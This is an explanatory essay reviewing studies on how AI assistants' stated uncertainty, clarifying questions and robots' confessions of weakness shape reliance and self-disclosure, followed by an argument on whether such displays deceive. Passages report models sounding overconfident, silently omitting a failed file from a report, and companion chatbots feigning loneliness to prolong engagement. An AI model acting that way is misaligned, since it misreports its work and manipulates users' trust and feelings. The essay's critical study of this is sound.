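The exact phrase can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers 4% of the time when they began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Agreement dropped much less in the medical experiment, where people also had a full paragraph of explanation and links to go on.

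### Doubt that tells people where to look

Which answers an assistant flags as doubtful matters more than how many it flags, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and flags 30 as doubtful. Of the flagged answers, 60% are right, so 12 are wrong. Of the other 70, 92% are right, so an average of 5.6 are wrong. Someone who checks the flagged answers and corrects every mistake in them still has an average of 5.6 errors.

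Now suppose that the same assistant makes the same 17.6 errors but attaches its 30 flags at random. On average, the flagged answers contain only 30% of the errors, so the same amount of checking leaves

$$17.6 - 0.30 \times 17.6 \approx 12.3 \text{ errors}.$$

Both versions of the assistant say "I'm not sure" 30 times and would seem equally humble to a listener, but only the first version helps the user find the mistakes.

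Calibration isn't quite enough to achieve this. If the assistant said "I'm about 82% sure" before all 100 answers, it would be well calibrated, since 82.4% of them are right, but the user wouldn't know which ones to check. The assistant also has to express more doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

The example optimistically assumes that people catch every mistake in the answers they check. In a pilot reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each reviewed an AI answer that contradicted its own sources, and only one identified the error. If the user in the example caught half of the mistakes in the flagged answers, 11.6 errors would remain with the informative flags and 15.0 with the random ones.

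### Newer experiments on stated doubt

More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions in a design modelled on the 2024 experiment. They displayed uncertainty estimates obtained from the language model itself, whereas the earlier experiment had expressed doubt in words at random. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw the doubtful words shaded red, and a third saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step. A control group saw no estimates.

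None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram didn't change agreement, but it made people check less. They clicked on a source for 32% of the questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the control group. They were also less confident in their own answers. People seem to have treated the diagram as a replacement for outside evidence, although its scores came from the same model as the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues note that such scores are often overconfident, which may be why they didn't help people find the mistakes.

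A modest tone can also persuade. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people stated how strongly they believed various claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. Beliefs changed most after detailed responses in a moderately confident tone. Highly confident responses also changed beliefs, but led fewer people to switch sides. A moderately confident tone might therefore also be more effective for someone trying to spread a falsehood.

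When the AI sounded very unsure, people were more likely to move away from its position, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on.

Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and others in which people trusted an AI more, and did better at their task, when it expressed an appropriate degree of uncertainty than when it expressed too little or too much. This is hard to reconcile with the results on "I'm not sure", where people's belief in the system's trustworthiness did not change but their willingness to use it fell. One possible reason is that when a system expresses doubt at random, people have no chance to learn that its warnings are worth heeding. An experiment in which people used the same assistant for several weeks could test this, since they would learn how often its doubtful answers were wrong.

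In ordinary use, people check an AI's answers only slightly more often when it states doubt. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies to AI answers in 489,283 exchanges. About three quarters of the exchanges contained a claim or recommendation that the user could have questioned. When the answer contained uncertain language, users asked for evidence or confirmation, rather than carrying on, about 10% more often, and disputed the answer about 4% more often. In conversations about technical problems, users asked for confirmation more often but objected less often when answers were uncertain, which suggests that stated doubt sometimes leads users to work with the AI to find the fault instead of arguing with it.

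These are correlations, and assistants may hedge most in answers that people would have questioned anyway. Biswas and Lin also couldn't see whether anyone looked up the answer elsewhere. About 32% of the answers with a checkable claim seemed to invoke an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.3% included a web address. The software that detected appeals to authority produced many false positives, but the gap remains wide after correcting for them. If an answer is doubtful and names no source, the easiest way to check it is to ask the same assistant again.

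People might also respond to doubt by admitting doubts of their own. D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, found that Reddit forums where people acknowledged the limits of their knowledge tended to attract more posts of that kind. This could be because people pick up humility from each other or because humble people seek each other out. In a randomised experiment, the researchers also increased humility across several contentious topics without making people post less. These findings may not apply to AI assistants, because arguing about politics in public is very different from telling an assistant that you don't understand something.

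### How readily models express doubt

Research on how people react to doubt is of limited use if models rarely express it when they should. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises several studies of this problem. In a 2025 study, models tended to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty. In a 2023 study, they reported an average confidence of 94% however good their explanations were. In the invented example, such an assistant would give no useful flags. Researchers also found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or a user sounded anxious, which is when a person might need the explanation most. The models in these studies are older than those most people use now, so the figures may be out of date.

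A model that doesn't mention a failure serves the user worse than one that words a hedge badly. Someone who asks for a report on five files and gets a confident one based on four has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. But these omissions are easier to detect than misplaced doubt, because a log will usually record that the file was missing, and a builder can compare the log with what the model told the user.

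### Asking for help

A robot that asks for help reveals a limit and gives someone a way to deal with it. People often oblige, but they seem to respond to more than the robot's need. Srinivasan and Takayama (2016), in *Help Me Please*, had a robot ask 48 people for help and found that they responded almost 50% faster when they believed it was acting on its own than when they believed a person was operating it. Perhaps a robot with a human operator seems to have someone else to turn to. (The two effects from this experiment were among the four outliers that McKenna and colleagues removed.)

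Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, placed a robot outside a locked student dormitory and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so. When the robot posed as a food delivery service, 16 of 21 did. The robot was equally helpless in both cases, so its apparent purpose must have made the difference. The experiment was about security, and by that standard the people who helped made a mistake. A request for help can get people to cooperate with a machine they have no good reason to trust.

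Language models ask for help mainly through clarifying questions. A travel assistant that asks whether someone would prefer a cheap hotel or a central one is admitting that it lacks the information to choose. If people answer, they are sharing information in response to that admission. This is about as close as task-related displays of vulnerability come to prompting disclosure.

Whether people answer an assistant's questions depends on what else it gives them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes two small studies of AI systems that asked people for more context about their health questions. In the first, all or nearly all participants answered. In the second, where the AI also gave longer answers, only 1 of 10 answered directly, and more people moved on to a related question of their own. Participants said they valued the longer answers, but they were more likely to skim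 them. People seem to have little reason to give an assistant more context when it has already given them plenty to read.

An assistant's questions can also make people less careful. In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Each person received three prepared answers, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the limit was one. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed those preferences.

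People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39%. They also felt better understood and more satisfied. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the change in their behaviour.

Carelessness does not explain all of this. The assistant that asked questions gave people what they preferred, while the other one guessed, so some people may have rejected its faulty answers only because they wanted a different option. In the paragraphs that contained the errors, the difference in acceptance (66% compared with 57%) could be due to chance.

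The change requests people wrote provide better evidence. People who had answered the assistant's questions pointed out 23% of the errors in the parts of the decision it had asked about, compared with 37% of the errors in the other parts. After telling the assistant how they wanted a lock installed, for example, they seem to have assumed that it would get the rest of the installation right. A developer who adds clarifying questions could counter this by having the assistant list the user's requirements next to its answer, so that a two-week wait, for example, appears beside the user's one-week limit.

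An assistant also needs to know when to ask for clarification. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested whether models given ambiguous instructions for placing pieces would act or ask a question. The models asked more often when their estimates were spread over more possible pieces, but this signal was too weak to trigger questions reliably. GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, asked by far the most.

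Some admitted limits may encourage people to share because the limits protect them. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, mention an earlier experiment in which users felt less judged by a chatbot that presented itself as unable to remember them between conversations. A poor memory is a defect for someone working on a long project, but it gives someone with an embarrassing question a reason to ask. The effect may come more from that reassurance than from any appearance of weakness.

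### Bots that help by moving at random

Machines can also improve cooperation by behaving imperfectly without saying so. In *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) had 4,000 people play a colouring game in 230 networks of 20 positions each. Each player chose a colour and could see only their neighbours. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour. In some networks, they added three bots that usually made a sensible choice but sometimes picked a colour at random.

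Bots that made occasional random moves from the centre of the network cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%. Groups can get stuck when each player has settled on their own best available colour but a conflict remains. A random move makes the neighbours adjust, which can clear a conflict several steps away. The bots also changed how people played with each other, so the benefit spread beyond the bots' own neighbours.

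Christakis also worked on the Yale railway game, but the two experiments shouldn't be read as a single lesson about the value of imperfect machines. The colouring bots showed no vulnerability in the sense used here, because they didn't present themselves as fallible, apologise or ask for anything. A neighbour might have taken a random move for a blunder, but the explanation doesn't require anyone to notice a blunder or feel differently about the bot. The same moves should help even if players think they are deliberate. In the railway game, the robot made the same errors in both scripts, and only what it said differed.

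## Why a show of weakness might open people up

Researchers have several explanations for why a machine's confessions might make people more open. In an ordinary experiment, a robot that confesses usually also jokes, asks questions and sounds kind, so a positive result could fit most of these explanations equally well. To tell them apart, researchers have to test cases where the explanations predict different results.

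| Explanation | Idea | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | A disclosure creates a debt, which people repay at the same depth | The deeper the machine's disclosure about itself, the deeper the reply; stories about others create no debt |
| Licence | One member's admission makes admitting safe for everyone | People who merely overhear an admission own up to more mistakes, mainly where owning up is risky |
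| Low fear of judgement | A machine will not think less of anyone | People tell a machine more shameful things than they tell a person, even if it confesses nothing |
| Anthropomorphism | Weakness makes the machine seem to be someone | Confessions work only on people who come to see a mind in the machine |
| Relief through humour | Laughter relaxes people | Jokes work as well as confessions, and people talk more without becoming more intimate |
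| Responsiveness | People open up because they feel heard | Fitting replies work without a confession, and a confession without a fitting reply does not |

### Repaying a machine

The evidence for reciprocity is mixed. In two cases, people did not match the depth of a machine's disclosures. They gave Moon's computer deep answers after its remarks about hardware, and they told the factory robot arm less when it shared more.

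Kleinert and colleagues found some support for reciprocity in their written exchanges. Among participants who believed their partner was human, those whose partner scored higher on self-disclosure tended to score higher too. The correlation was 0.18, so the partner's score accounted for about 3% of the variation.

People might also match a machine's tone without feeling obliged to confide in return. The tailored chatbot characters seemed to affect when users confided more than how much they confided, which looks more like matching the tone of the last message than reciprocating. If people are matching tone, a story about somebody else's stress should open them up as much as a story about the machine's own. The experiment that compared the two found no clear difference, but it was too small to rule one out.

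People don't owe computers anything, so applying reciprocity to machines requires the further claim that people follow social rules with computers without thinking. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon made this case, known as "computers are social actors", in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000). In the strong version that Kang and Gratch (2014) describe, people respond to a computer as if it were human when it gives even minimal social cues. A cue such as speech triggers a habit such as politeness before people consider whether the habit makes sense with a machine. People can thank a voice assistant, for example, without believing that it has feelings.

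Later experiments cast doubt on the strong version. In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers* (Aharoni and Fridlund, 2006), people went through an online interview for a mock job with an interviewer that the researchers called either a human or a computer. The label did not affect people's impressions of the interviewer or the emotions they reported, but they showed more social expressions to the supposed human. If social cues were enough to set off the full response, the label should have made no difference.

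The AI label in the German experiment also reduced closeness and made people write less. In the three experiments in *Tell Me More!* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2021; not the circuit-tutor article with almost the same name), people disclosed more overall to a human than to a humanoid robot or a voice assistant. These findings are consistent with a weaker claim, that people apply social rules to machines but less fully than to each other.

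Even the weaker claim doesn't predict which social rule people will apply. Someone who hears a robot arm pass on a colleague's story could respond to it socially either by confiding something in return or by holding back, as they would with a gossip.

### Permission to admit mistakes

The licence explanation is the closest to Edmondson's work on teams. The railway game tested it most directly. The robot's admissions didn't lead players to own up more often, but nearly all of them were already doing so.

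There is better evidence that people can make each other feel free to open up. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025; CUIs are conversational user interfaces, such as chatbots) describes a study of an online community where people shared stories about their mental health. Some who had expected others to judge or stigmatise them felt less anxious and more open to support after reading other people's concrete stories.

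Those stories came from people who had taken the same risk. When a colleague admits an expensive mistake and keeps their job, everyone else learns something about how the boss treats mistakes. A robot has no job to lose, so its admission is weak evidence of what would happen to a person. The way people treat the robot afterwards could be more informative. A manager who responds calmly to its error may seem more approachable, although employees could reasonably suspect that the manager would be less patient with them.

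If licence is the explanation, a machine should do better by telling people that others have made the same admission and come to no harm. Some students in the stress experiment found it comforting to hear about other people's troubles. The robot arm's stories had no such benefit, but we would expect little from them on this explanation, because they didn't show that it was safe to confide at work.

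### Laughter

Humour is a better explanation for the results of the railway game than for those of the experiments on confiding. It would lead us to expect people to talk more, but not necessarily to reveal more, and Traeger and colleagues measured only how much they talked. Humour could still explain why the effect on talking time didn't fade as the jokes grew stale, because a group that has relaxed can keep chatting after it tires of them. But the players may have laughed more because the conversation was livelier, rather than the other way round.

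Humour and vulnerability would be hard to separate completely, because a machine's confession can itself be funny. More people laughed at the robot receptionist when it admitted to being nervous and forgetful. A test of vulnerability alone would therefore need a robot that only apologises, and does so solemnly.

### A listener with no opinion of you

People decide what to reveal partly by guessing what the listener will think. This draws on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to others. In Cox's account, people weigh the benefits of disclosing something against the risks, including the risk that the listener will judge them. Someone who thinks a chatbot forms no opinion of them has one less reason to hold back.

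*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites a meta-analysis in which people disclosed more when a computer administered an assessment than with traditional methods. The difference was especially large for illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. This is what we would expect if people disclose more when they have less fear of judgement. Reciprocity can't easily explain it, because a computer form doesn't usually include any disclosures of its own.

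Gratch and colleagues then tested the idea with a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen who asked people where they were from, how well they slept and what they were proud of. They told some participants that the interviewer was fully automated, and others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing the interviewer's lines. In both groups, a person controlled some of the interviews and software controlled the rest.

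Those who believed the interviewer was automated reported less fear that it would judge them (16.5 points compared with 18.6, p = 0.03). They also scored lower on a questionnaire about trying to make a good impression (56.3 compared with 59.8, p = 0.05). It made no difference to either score who was really in control. The article gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its own test statistic implies about half that:

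$$d \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{F}{df}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{4.90}{130}} \approx 0.39.$$

These questionnaire scores don't measure what people revealed. Lucas and colleagues also published the experiment in a journal article that includes evidence about behaviour. According to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company*, both human coders and face-reading software found that people shared more openly, including by showing sadness, when they believed the interviewer was automated.

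The researchers recruited 239 people but analysed at most 145. They excluded most of the others for answering incorrectly when asked who had controlled the interviewer. These exclusions could have exaggerated the difference. People who were told the system was automated but suspected a hidden human may have been unusually wary, and removing them would lower the average fear among those told it was automated.

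The experiment also varied two things at once, because participants who believed a person was operating the interviewer also believed a stranger was watching them live. One of them said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." People may therefore have been reacting to an audience, regardless of what they thought of machines. The experiment could have included a third group who believed the interviewer was automated but knew a doctor would read the transcript later. If they had been as afraid as the people who thought they were being watched live, the automated interviewer's advantage would have come from privacy.

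It is harder to explain why people in the 2021 experiments told a human more than they told a robot or a voice assistant, or why the AI label in Germany didn't make people's answers more personal. Fear of judgement may matter only when people have something to be ashamed of. Students describing a treasured memory to a stranger they will never meet have little to fear, whether that stranger is a human or a machine.

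In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025) mention an experiment in which people with high social anxiety felt less anxious when they expected to talk with a robot rather than a person. If people confide in machines because they have little fear of being judged by them, then socially anxious people, who fear judgement more than most, should benefit most from doing so.

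Under this explanation, a machine doesn't need to confess weakness for people to open up, and doing so could make them more or less open. A chatbot that admits to mistakes might seem in no position to look down on anyone, but one that says a user's remark hurt it has shown that it reacts to what people tell it.

Cox proposes a different way to reassure people: showing them the chatbot's reasoning as it prepares a reply, including a statement that it will not judge them. Another version would display a machine-like score for how much shame a message expresses. Neither idea has been tested in an experiment, and a shame score could easily make people feel judged.

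### Nobody or somebody?

Anthropomorphism and low fear of judgement could both explain why people open up to machines, but they predict opposite effects when a robot shows vulnerability. A robot that confesses loneliness seems more like a person. This should make people more open if they confide in machines because they see them as human, but less open if they do so to avoid being judged by a person.

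Several findings suggest that people disclose more when the listener seems less like a person. Cox cites an experiment in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a bodiless voice than to an animated character or a human interviewer. In another, people were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to a person or an AI assistant. Gratch and colleagues mention a study in which patients who talked with a virtual human increasingly gave answers that made them look good, while those who used a text-based system did so less and less. Perhaps patients gradually began to treat the virtual human as someone whose opinion mattered.

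The five-week experiment by Laban and colleagues suggests the opposite. Thirty-four people who cared for a relative or friend talked with the robot Pepper by video call twice a week. In each call, Pepper asked three questions about everyday subjects such as work, money or friends, and a hidden experimenter triggered its prewritten lines. The average answer grew from 52 words in the first session to 111 in the tenth, according to the fitted trend. Over the same period, participants' rating of Pepper's ability to sense and feel rose from 55 to 70 out of 100. An earlier study with 39 people from the general population also found that disclosure increased over the sessions.

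People told Pepper more as it came to seem more like a person, but this doesn't show that one change caused the other. Every participant followed the same schedule, so practice at answering questions on a video call could explain the longer answers. Longer answers also aren't necessarily more intimate. People's own ratings of how much they disclosed rose by less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

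The analysis of the AI counsellor Cure gave some support to anthropomorphism as an explanation, but it looked at how people rated the counsellor, not what they told it. Cox notes that studies of social presence and disclosure have produced conflicting results.

Both explanations could be partly right, because people may want a listener that is enough like a person to understand them but not enough like one to think badly of them or tell others. Gratch and colleagues hoped to achieve this with an interviewer that nods, smiles and says "I'm sorry to hear that" while nobody watches. But they used the same interviewer for everyone, so they showed that removing the observer helps but not that the nods, smiles and sympathy do.

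If this is right, the effect of a machine's confession should depend on what the person has to say. A lonely person may welcome a partner that seems to know the feeling, but someone deciding whether to mention a gambling debt may prefer one that seems to feel nothing. Researchers could test this by asking some users about loneliness and others about something shameful, and having the same chatbot confess a weakness to only some of the users in each group. Averaging the results across both topics could hide two opposite effects that cancel out.

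### Being heard

Responsiveness means showing a speaker that they have been heard and understood, which doesn't require a robot to confess anything. In *A Robot That Listens*, Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025) tested a robot that made no confessions. Sixty people answered nine questions from the Fast Friends Procedure, including one about their most terrible memory. The robot, a Furhat, has an animated face that can change expression. For a third of the participants, it only asked the questions. For another third, it also reacted while they spoke, for example with "oh wow!" or "oh no...", using a language model to choose reactions that suited the mood of what they were saying. For the rest, it did all this and then reflected each answer back in a sentence or two, without judging it or asking anything further.

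| Median or average | Questions only | With reactions | With reactions and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount said (median) | 249 | 500 | 626 |
| Depth of feelings, 1–3 (median) | 1.44 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| "Seemed to pay attention", 1–4 (average) | 2.45 | 2.60 | 3.40 |

(Tran and colleagues call the amounts numbers of utterances, but figures this high for nine answers are more likely to be words.)

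People said significantly more to the robot that reflected their answers than to the one that only asked questions. The evidence that they also said deeper things is weaker. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of three measures of depth. A test for a steady rise across the groups was significant for feelings (p = 0.046) and for the amount of personal information (p = 0.049). Tran and colleagues had predicted that order, so the test is reasonable, but both results are barely significant. People who say twice as much also have more opportunities to mention a feeling.

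The results in the table also cast doubt on the idea that people open up because they feel heard. Most of the extra talk came with the robot's short reactions, although people did not rate that robot as a significantly better listener. The reflections greatly improved the listening ratings but added relatively little talk. People may simply take an "uh-huh" as a cue to carry on. Groups of 20 are too small to be sure, but the results suggest that a machine can keep people talking without making them feel understood. Participants also did not find the reflecting robot significantly more empathetic or feel significantly closer to it. The median closeness rating was 2 out of 7 for all three robots.

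Warm replies have clearer effects on closeness. In the first experiment in *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026), 163 people chatted freely for eight minutes with a chatbot that was warm and empathetic, factual, or left on its default settings. They felt closest to the warm one. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, adds that the default version performed much like the factual one, and that people thought the warm one was more capable of emotion. The warm style therefore made the chatbot seem both more responsive and more human, and either impression could have produced the closeness.

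A second experiment, with 158 people, also varied whether the chatbot asked deep questions or made small talk. Deep questions led people to disclose more. Those who disclosed more saw the chatbot as more responsive, and those who saw it as more responsive felt closer to it. Telari and colleagues thus give good reason to think that people feel closer to a chatbot after disclosing because they see it as responsive. But disclosure comes first in their analysis, which therefore doesn't show that seeing a chatbot as responsive leads people to disclose more.

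Meng and Dai (2021), in *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots*, compared the effects of emotional support and self-disclosure. People discussed something stressful in their lives with a chatbot or a human partner, who offered support, disclosed something in return, did both, or did neither. Support reduced stress and worry by making the partner seem supportive, and this worked better with a human than with a chatbot. Adding a disclosure strengthened the effect of support on worry. But a chatbot that disclosed without offering support reduced stress less than one that didn't respond to the person's stress at all.

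This fits the responsiveness explanation well. When a person describes a family illness and the chatbot replies with its own troubles, the focus shifts from the person to the chatbot. If the chatbot acknowledges the illness first, its own disclosure may show that it has understood. But Meng and Dai measured relief, and a conversation that relieves people doesn't necessarily lead them to reveal more.

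A reply also has to fit what the person said. In a laboratory experiment summarised by City University of Hong Kong, people felt more emotionally validated when a chatbot responded to their own messages than when it gave generic feedback. Generic replies did more harm if the researchers had labelled the chatbot an expert, presumably because people expected more of it.

The results with Pepper don't fit neatly with the responsiveness explanation. Pepper followed a fixed script, and Laban and colleagues acknowledge that it could give only limited feedback, yet people told it more each week. *Opening Up to Social Robots* (Laban, Kappas and colleagues, 2023), a further analysis of the earlier 39-person study, reports that people spoke for longer when they found Pepper's responses more comforting. But comfort and disclosure both rose over the five weeks, which could by itself produce some of this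 link.

The same analysis found that people disclosed more when they felt lower, lonelier or more stressed, and that introverts disclosed more than others. But in the single-session stress experiment, the most stressed students said the least. People under stress may need several meetings before they open up, or only those who find the conversations useful may keep coming back. Laban and colleagues also suggest that putting feelings into words can help people whatever the listener replies. If so, a regular appointment and a question may be enough to get them talking.

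### How much of this needs vulnerability?

Only licence strictly requires the machine to show weakness. Reciprocity requires it to disclose something, but not necessarily a weakness. A face or a warm manner can make a machine seem like somebody even if it never mentions any troubles. Its jokes don't have to be about its own failings. People fear judgement less when they think nobody is listening, whether or not the machine shows weakness. A machine can also listen well without mentioning itself.

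Vulnerability therefore seems unnecessary for getting people to confide, and unreliable on its own. It may help once the machine is already responding well, as it did in reducing worry in Meng and Dai's experiment, but a builder who had to choose between a confession and a fitting reply should choose the reply. The effect of vulnerability in teams is less certain, because nobody has tested the vulnerable script's confessions separately from its jokes and stories.

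The missing experiment would compare four machines: one that only listens well, one that only confesses, one that does both and one that does neither. Meng and Dai came close to this design. Repeating it with raters who judge how much people reveal, but don't know which machine each person talked to, would show whether a confession adds anything to good listening.

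## Whether a machine's show of vulnerability is deceptive

A robot's confession can be wrong to use even if it gets people talking. Several of the displays of vulnerability in these experiments were untrue: the circuit tutor had no friends to miss, Cure had never felt held back by high expectations, and the robot arm described conversations that never took place. Philosophers have argued about such illusions since at least 2002, and some deny that a robot deceives anyone by claiming a feeling.

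### The argument

The case against displays of vulnerability has five premises:

1. A display of vulnerability presents the machine as having an inner state, such as loneliness, or as facing a real risk, such as being wrong.
2. The machine lacks that state or risk, or nobody knows that it has it.
3. The builder chose the display because people respond to it as if it were real.
4. Producing a belief or feeling in this way is deceptive.
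5. Deception is wrong unless something outweighs it.

If all five hold, the display is wrong unless something outweighs it.

Premise 2 covers ignorance as well as falsehood. If a seller says that a used car has never been in an accident, but hasn't checked, the buyer has a fair complaint even if the claim turns out to be true. The robot ethicists Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell count this reckless disregard for the truth as deception.

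Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. In external state deception, a robot misleads people about the world, as when a medical robot talks someone into treatment they don't need. In superficial state deception, it seems to have a feeling or ability it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals a feeling or ability it has. A robot's false claim to be lonely would belong to the second category, which Danaher argues usually isn't deception at all.

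### Does the machine lack the feeling?

Danaher bases this on a view he calls ethical behaviourism. People can't look inside a partner's mind to check for love, so they judge by behaviour. If a robot behaved in all the same ways, they would have the same grounds for believing that it cared, even though it was made of metal. Danaher claims that behaviour is the best evidence of feelings, not that feelings are nothing more than behaviour.

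This is a serious objection to premise 2, but it applies to few of the displays researchers have tested. Danaher requires the behaviour to be complete and consistent. Painted eyes, for example, don't show that a robot can see, so a doubtful owner should check whether it can describe their clothes or follow them around the room with its gaze. The circuit tutor's loneliness was little more than a recorded line, and students had only one session to look for other signs of it.

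The builder also knows more than the user. Behaviour is good evidence of a feeling only if the feeling could have helped to cause it. The people who wrote the tutor's line knew that the tutor would play it whatever its inner state, but a student had only the tutor's behaviour to go on.

Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, take the more radical view that emotional signals serve to coordinate people's behaviour, so a signal is true to the extent that it does this well. The tutor's line does badly even by this standard. When a friend mentions being lonely, the listener learns that a visit would help, but a visit does nothing for the tutor. If getting the student to open up were enough to make the line true, any lie that worked would also be true.

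### Does the builder have to intend it?

In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh points out that robots can't intend anything and that their designers usually want to make communication natural, not to create false beliefs. If deception requires an intention to mislead, premise 4 is false for most social robots.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reply that deception doesn't require intention. Birds leave the viceroy butterfly alone because it looks like an inedible species, although nobody planned the resemblance. Some people with dementia take a toy doll for a real baby and give up their bed for it, although the toymaker never meant to deceive them. Sharkey and Sharkey conclude that people are deceived if they believe a robot cares about them, whatever its makers intended.

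Their definition may be too broad to assign blame. Someone can pity a robot vacuum cleaner that is stuck under a sofa without any encouragement from the manufacturer. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) distinguishes anthropomorphism, in which users see human qualities in a robot, from anthropomimesis, in which developers design such qualities into it. If the vacuum cleaner announces that it is sad, the manufacturer is mainly responsible.

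A system that learns from feedback may show vulnerability without anyone having chosen the display. *Replika in the Metaverse* (McStay, 2022) describes how the companion app Replika predicted which messages users were likely to upvote before it sent them. If users reward expressions of loneliness, a system like this could produce more of them even if nobody at the company wrote one. Premise 3 should therefore include displays selected by a process the company set up, as well as those a person wrote.

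### People who know it is a machine

The most common defence is that users aren't fooled. Sorell and Draper, whom Sharkey and Sharkey criticise, think a robot's design is deceptive only if it makes people believe the robot is a real human or animal. By that standard, Paro, a furry robot seal used in therapy, deceives hardly anyone. McStay cites a study of user reviews in which people seemed to trust the chatbot Replika more because they knew it wasn't human.

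But knowing that something is a machine doesn't tell a user whether it has feelings. Van Maris et al., in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, say that emotional deception could occur when a user believes that a robot really experiences the emotions it expresses. Some users do believe this about machines, including the people mentioned earlier who confided more readily in a chatbot they thought could feel.

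Damiano and Dumouchel offer a better version of this defence, arguing that emotional cues trigger reactions automatically, without requiring any belief, so there is no false belief to object to. They may be right about the psychology, but that would make the practice more worrying in one respect, because telling people the truth wouldn't protect them. Sharkey and Sharkey similarly doubt that a robot could prevent attachment by constantly reminding its owner that it is only a machine.

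*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026) describes a way to avoid arguing over the word "deception". Marchegiani, one of the writers it covers, thinks the problem is people's false beliefs about chatbots and the effects on their autonomy, whether or not anyone meant to mislead them. Premise 4 is easier to defend as the claim that these displays either deceive people or influence them in a way that bypasses their judgement.

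### Fiction and tact

Coeckelbergh notes that nobody objects to children's films in which bears and rabbits talk about their emotions. His later article *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (2017) compares the illusions of speaking machines to stage magic, where the audience takes part in the performance and may know that it is a trick. On this view premise 1 is false, because a robot that says it is lonely is playing a character and does not present the loneliness as real.

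This is a good defence when people have chosen the fiction. Someone who picks a character on an entertainment platform knows that a writer or a program made up its life. The students who met the circuit tutor had come to build a circuit, and they had no indication of which remarks were instruction and which belonged to the character. Sharkey and Sharkey add that very young children and people with cognitive impairments are less likely to see through the performance. Some participants in the German experiment had no fictional frame at all, because they were told that an AI's answers came from a person.

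Film audiences also aren't asked for anything in return. A sad cartoon rabbit may make children cry, but it doesn't then ask what makes them sad and record their answers.

Tact is harder to dismiss, because people often show each other feelings they don't have. Isaac and Bridewell imagine someone who is asked for an opinion of a friend's poem and replies, "you must have put a lot of work into it". The reply avoids the question but helps the friendship. They argue that robots will need some of this skill, and that deception is acceptable when it serves a greater good.

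However, a tactful person usually withholds an opinion rather than inventing a past. Some philosophers use the sociology of everyday life, especially Erving Goffman's work, to argue that people can be friends with robots. Coggins (2025) reads the same literature as showing that friendship requires people to be honest with each other about their biographies, a condition that robots can't meet. A colleague who exaggerates their sympathy still has a real life that people can learn about by getting to know them.

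It also matters who benefits. Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve and calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which one man writes another's love letters. A companion app's expressions of loneliness may mainly keep the conversation going, whereas the friend's evasive answer protects a friendship. According to McStay, the creators of Microsoft's Xiaoice, a chatbot with more than 200 million users, measured its success partly by how many turns a conversation lasted.

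### When the benefit is real

Premise 5 allows for exceptions, and some deceptions help people. Sharkey and Sharkey cite evidence that robot pets such as Paro can improve the wellbeing of vulnerable users, and they think deception in robotics is wrong only when it harms individuals or society. Robert Sparrow is stricter. He thinks an imaginary relationship with a robot violates a duty to see the world as it is, and that making robots that encourage such relationships is unethical.

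Sparrow's duty seems too demanding for a person with advanced dementia who finds comfort in a robot seal. Coeckelbergh also thinks it paternalistic for experts to tell contented users that their experience is an illusion. But that objection applies to lecturing users, and the argument here is about what builders design, since a company can leave out a false line about loneliness without telling anyone how to live.

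A benefit counts in favour of a false display of vulnerability only if an honest display would not have achieved it. In the experiments, supportive replies and good questions got people to open up, or made them feel closer, without the machine claiming to have human troubles, whereas confessions had inconsistent effects. A builder who wants people to feel heard therefore has little need for false confessions.

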